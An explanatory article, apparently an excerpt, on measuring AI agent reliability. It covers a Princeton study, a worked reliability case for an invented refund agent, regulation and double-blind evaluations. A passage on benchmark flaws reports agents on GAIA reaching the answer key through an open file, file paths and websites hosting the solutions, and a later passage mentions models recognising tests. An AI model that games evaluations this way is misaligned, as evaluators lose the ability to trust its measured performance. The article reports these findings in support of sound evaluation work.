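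The evidence on confidence is less encouraging for the shop. On τ-bench, the benchmark closest to refunds, most models' confidence was no better than chance at identifying failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did even modestly better. GPT-5's AUROC of 0.92 on medical questions is therefore weak evidence of how well its confidence would identify failures at a refund desk.

More capable models are also not always more consistent. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a task in more ways. Agents tended to use the same types of action from run to run but in a different order. On τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

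Older kinds of model show a similar lack of agreement between measures. Cooper, Kochenderfer and several co-authors (2023) proposed assessing machine-learning systems on five properties, including calibration and robustness to changed conditions. They tested more than 500 models on three datasets. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, their main finding was that improvements in the five properties were mostly independent. A good result on one property is therefore a poor reason to skip testing the others.

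### Two objections and the study's limits

Agents with imperfect accuracy need a separate reliability score, because two agents with the same accuracy can fail as differently as Agents A and B. Rabanser and colleagues address the objection that a sufficiently capable agent would not need one. They accept this for an agent that never fails, since it is automatically consistent and can truthfully report full confidence every time, but reply that current agents are far from perfect accuracy.

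In their post, Rabanser and colleagues estimate that in unsupervised high-stakes work, the pattern of failures stops mattering only once accuracy reaches 99.9% to 99.999%. They doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach it. Their estimate is a judgement rather than a calculation, and the accuracy needed must depend on the stakes. With 4,000 refund requests a month, 99.9% accuracy would leave about four wrong decisions, which a shop could probably correct however unpredictable they were, but a hospital could not count on correcting four wrong doses.

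The other objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. Users may want varied answers when brainstorming, and an agent that always follows the same steps may adapt less well when something unexpected happens. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can reweight or drop any measure that conflicts with their goals. This is sensible, but it means the overall score can't provide one ranking of agents that suits every user.

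The study acknowledges several limits. It used two benchmarks, with only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each. A language model judged safety. Running at temperature 0 may overstate the consistency of agents that work best at a higher setting. There were also only 26 airline tasks. With one run per task, a score of 80% would have an error bar of about 15 points, and repeating the same tasks narrows it only partly. The newest model tested dates from May 2026, so the study doesn't cover GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

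The benchmarks also had flaws. When an answer key is wrong, an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident, and removing the faulty τ-bench tasks improved predictability for almost every agent. On GAIA, the team found that agents could get access to the correct answers. One file in a folder they could open contained the answer, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and some agents went directly to websites hosting the solutions. The team blocked all three routes before publishing its final results.

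### From a set of scores to a claim

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure, for a stated period and under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues don't calculate this probability for agents in general because nobody has agreed on what counts as a failure, an agent may encounter any web page or instruction, and its software and users keep changing. They call their measures a working substitute until the field has the definitions needed for that calculation.

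A single shop can supply them now. It can decide what counts as a wrong refund, sample its own customers' messages and restrict what the agent may handle. It can't use the Princeton scores for this purpose, because handling airline bookings is a different task from handling kettle returns. CSET's *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability* raises the general problem of choosing laboratory measures that justify confidence in real use.

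Engineers call the resulting document a reliability case, a written argument that links a claim to its evidence and lists the conditions under which the claim no longer holds. Pan and colleagues filled one in for driverless cars, with entries for the intended function, operating envelope, failure definition, measures, tests, monitoring and limits. They recommend writing a reliability case before giving a system more autonomy.

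### A reliability case for an invented refund agent

The agent in this example and all its figures are invented. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, applies the 30-day rule and pays approved refunds. The shop receives 4,000 requests a month.

**Operating envelope.** The claim covers signed-in customers who write in English through the website's chat window about orders under $200, while the order database is working. It applies to one version of the model, prompt and tools. Ordinary software checks the sign-in and the amount, and sends everything outside the envelope to staff.

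**Failures and limits.** The shop sorts failures by the harm they do and sets a limit for each class.

| Severity | Example | Limit (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Opens another customer's account or pays the wrong person | 1 in 100,000 requests |
| Serious | Refuses a valid refund or pays an invalid one | 1 in 100 |
| Minor | Makes the right decision but explains it confusingly | 1 in 20 |

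An agent could meet all these limits by passing every request to staff. The shop therefore also requires it to decide at least 70% of requests itself.

By the rule of three, showing that critical failures occur in at most 1 in 100,000 trials would take 300,000 trials without one. The shop instead puts a short permission check between the agent and the payment system, written in ordinary code that the agent can't change. The check accepts only orders that belong to the signed-in customer.

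The shop then runs 3,000 conversations in which a simulated customer tries to access someone else's order. The agent attempts a forbidden action in four of them, and the check blocks all four. This doesn't prove a rate of 1 in 100,000 either. The strictest part of the claim therefore depends on the check, because engineers can read every line of it and trace what it does with each kind of order, which they can't do with the model.

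**Serious failures.** Staff work out the right decision for each test request before the agent sees it. The table gives 95% upper bounds.

| Test (illustrative) | Result | Upper bound | Limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 random past requests | 5 wrong decisions | 0.9% | 1% | Pass |
| 300 returns on days 28 to 32 | 9 wrong decisions | 5.2% | 1% | Fail |
| 300 messages full of typos | 9 wrong decisions | 5.2% | 1% | Fail |
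| 300 requests with the database down | 0 guesses | 1.0% | 1% | Pass |
| 200 requests, five runs each | 4 with mixed decisions | 4.6% | 5% | Pass |

The first three results look contradictory, but they fit together. Suppose 10% of real messages are full of typos and 5% concern returns on days 28 to 32. If the agent gets 3% of each group wrong and almost nothing else, its overall error rate is:

0.10 × 3% + 0.05 × 3% = 0.45%

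That is close to the 0.42% error rate in the random sample (5 errors in 1,200). If the shop had tested only that sample, it would have approved an agent that treats two groups of customers much worse than the rest.

The database test uses complete outages because brief faults that clear up would show little about what the agent does when it can't get the facts. The agent should then pass the customer to staff.

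The shop makes two changes. Staff now handle returns on days 28 to 32, about 200 a month. When a message is hard to read, the agent now shows the customer a list of orders and asks them to pick one before it decides on the return. Nobody can tell by inspecting the model what else the second change affects, so the shop repeats all the tests that still apply, using fresh requests. Reusing the old requests would mostly show that the fix works on the cases that prompted it.

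This time the agent makes no mistakes in 300 messages full of typos and two in 1,200 random requests from the narrower envelope. The upper bounds on its error rates are 1.0% and 0.5%. It again passes the other tests.

The reliability case does not use the agent's stated confidence. Two errors in 1,200 decisions are far too few to show whether low confidence predicts mistakes, and the τ-bench results give little reason to assume that it does.

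**Human review.** Rabanser and colleagues distinguish automation, where an agent's output takes effect directly, from augmentation, where a person approves it first. They argue that automation requires much higher reliability. The shop automates approvals but has staff confirm every refusal, because a customer who is wrongly refused may never complain.

If one request in ten leads to a refusal, the shop has 400 refusals to review each month, which takes 20 hours at three minutes each. Reviewers enter their own decision before they see the agent's, so that they don't just agree with it. The shop also includes a few deliberately wrong refusals to measure how many the reviewers catch. Until it has that figure, the shop doesn't count the review toward its reliability claim.

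During the first month, staff confirm the payments too. Pan and colleagues recommend starting this way, with irreversible actions blocked until the controls have been shown to work in real use.

To monitor the agent, staff recheck 100 of its approvals each month, chosen at random. At that pace, it would take three months without an error to support the 1% limit from live decisions alone. The shop also sends the agent 200 sentinel questions each week, and five or more failures raise an alarm. At an error rate of 0.5%, the shop expects about one failure a week and a false alarm roughly once in five years. If the error rate jumped to 3%, the alarm would go off in about 70% of weeks. The shop also stops the agent the same day if there is a single critical failure.

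After all this, the shop can write its claim for serious failures:

> For requests inside the stated envelope, this version of the agent makes a wrong decision on no more than 1 request in 100. The evidence supports this at the 95% confidence level, provided requests resemble those of the past three months.

The claim is much narrower than "the agent is 99% reliable". It leaves out the day-30 returns that caused the trouble, and it depends on staff having defined failure well. If nobody thought to count a rude refusal as a failure, no test in the case would detect one.

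### Changes that void the evidence

A reliability case goes out of date when the system or its surroundings change, but some of the evidence may survive.

| Change | What the shop has to redo |
|---|---|
| New model version, prompt or temperature | All tests of the agent's behaviour |
| Refund period extended to 45 days | The prompt, the right answers and the tests near the new boundary |
| Sales to a new country | The envelope and the tests of wording and date formats |
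| New database or payment tool | Complete test conversations, outages and the permission check |
| More messages full of typos | The calculation of the overall error rate |

The evidence for the permission check still holds when the model is replaced, because the check doesn't depend on the model. This is another advantage of putting the strictest requirement in ordinary code.

The last row needs no new tests as long as the messages are of the same kind as before. Because the shop measured each group separately, it can combine the same error rates in new proportions. If the share of typo-filled messages had risen from 10% to 30%, the original agent's overall error rate would have risen from 0.45% to 1.05%, above the limit.

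The shop cannot see some changes, including updates that a provider makes without renaming the model. The case therefore also has an expiry date, say three months after the tests, even if every weekly check has passed.

### Who asks for this evidence

Nobody outside the shop may ever ask to see its reliability case, but the law will require evidence for some more consequential systems. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act concerns high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring and lending. Auryth's *Reliability metrics*, a page about legal AI, summarises the article as requiring suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for as long as these systems are in use, so a test before launch would not be enough.

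These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). An ordinary refund assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

In the United States, NIST offers voluntary guidance. Its AI Risk Management Framework treats being "valid and reliable" as the foundation of trustworthy AI, and its definition of reliability includes a time period and stated conditions. A more detailed draft, AI 800-2, covers three stages of automated benchmark testing: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

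Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which Rabanser's group sent to NIST in March, praises that structure but objects to the draft's focus on capability. The group wants repeated trials to be a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats them mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The group also asks NIST to add tests of stated confidence and to have evaluators report worst cases as well as averages.

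Another NIST draft, the TEVV-Athlon framework, is closer to what the shop did. As Pan and colleagues describe it, evaluators state their objectives, build tests for the context, run them and then question the evidence. Neither draft specifies how many wrong refunds are acceptable.

### Who can check it

A company that tests its own model has an interest in the result, so outside evaluators can make the evidence more credible. But they need access to the model, and when the model is closed, one side has had to take a risk. If evaluators send their questions through the company's online service, the company could see them and later train on them. If the company hands over the weights, it risks losing intellectual property. Companies have offered contracts and promises not to keep logs, but evaluators have to trust the companies to honor them.

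On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot intended to remove this choice. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test in which the evaluator can't see the model's weights and Google can't see the evaluator's prompts. Both sides load their material into an enclave, a sealed part of a computer that hides its contents from the people who run the machine. Cryptographic checks let each side verify the arrangement.

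OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, coordinated by software that the nonprofit wrote. AVERI, an AI evaluation group, used unreleased prompts from the benchmark consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. Google couldn't see the prompts or the model's answers. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had tried a similar arrangement in 2024, but with a public model and public test data, so neither side had a secret to protect.

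The pilot addresses one weakness in the evidence, that a model may score well because its developer has seen the questions. It wouldn't have stopped the agents that looked up GAIA's answers online, since those were already public. It also doesn't prevent a model from recognising that it is being tested. The two announcements report no scores, so they show that the procedure works but not how reliable the model is.

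A double-blind score could help the shop choose between models. But the score would describe a model without the shop's prompt, tools, permission check or customers, so the shop would still have to run its own tests of the complete agent.
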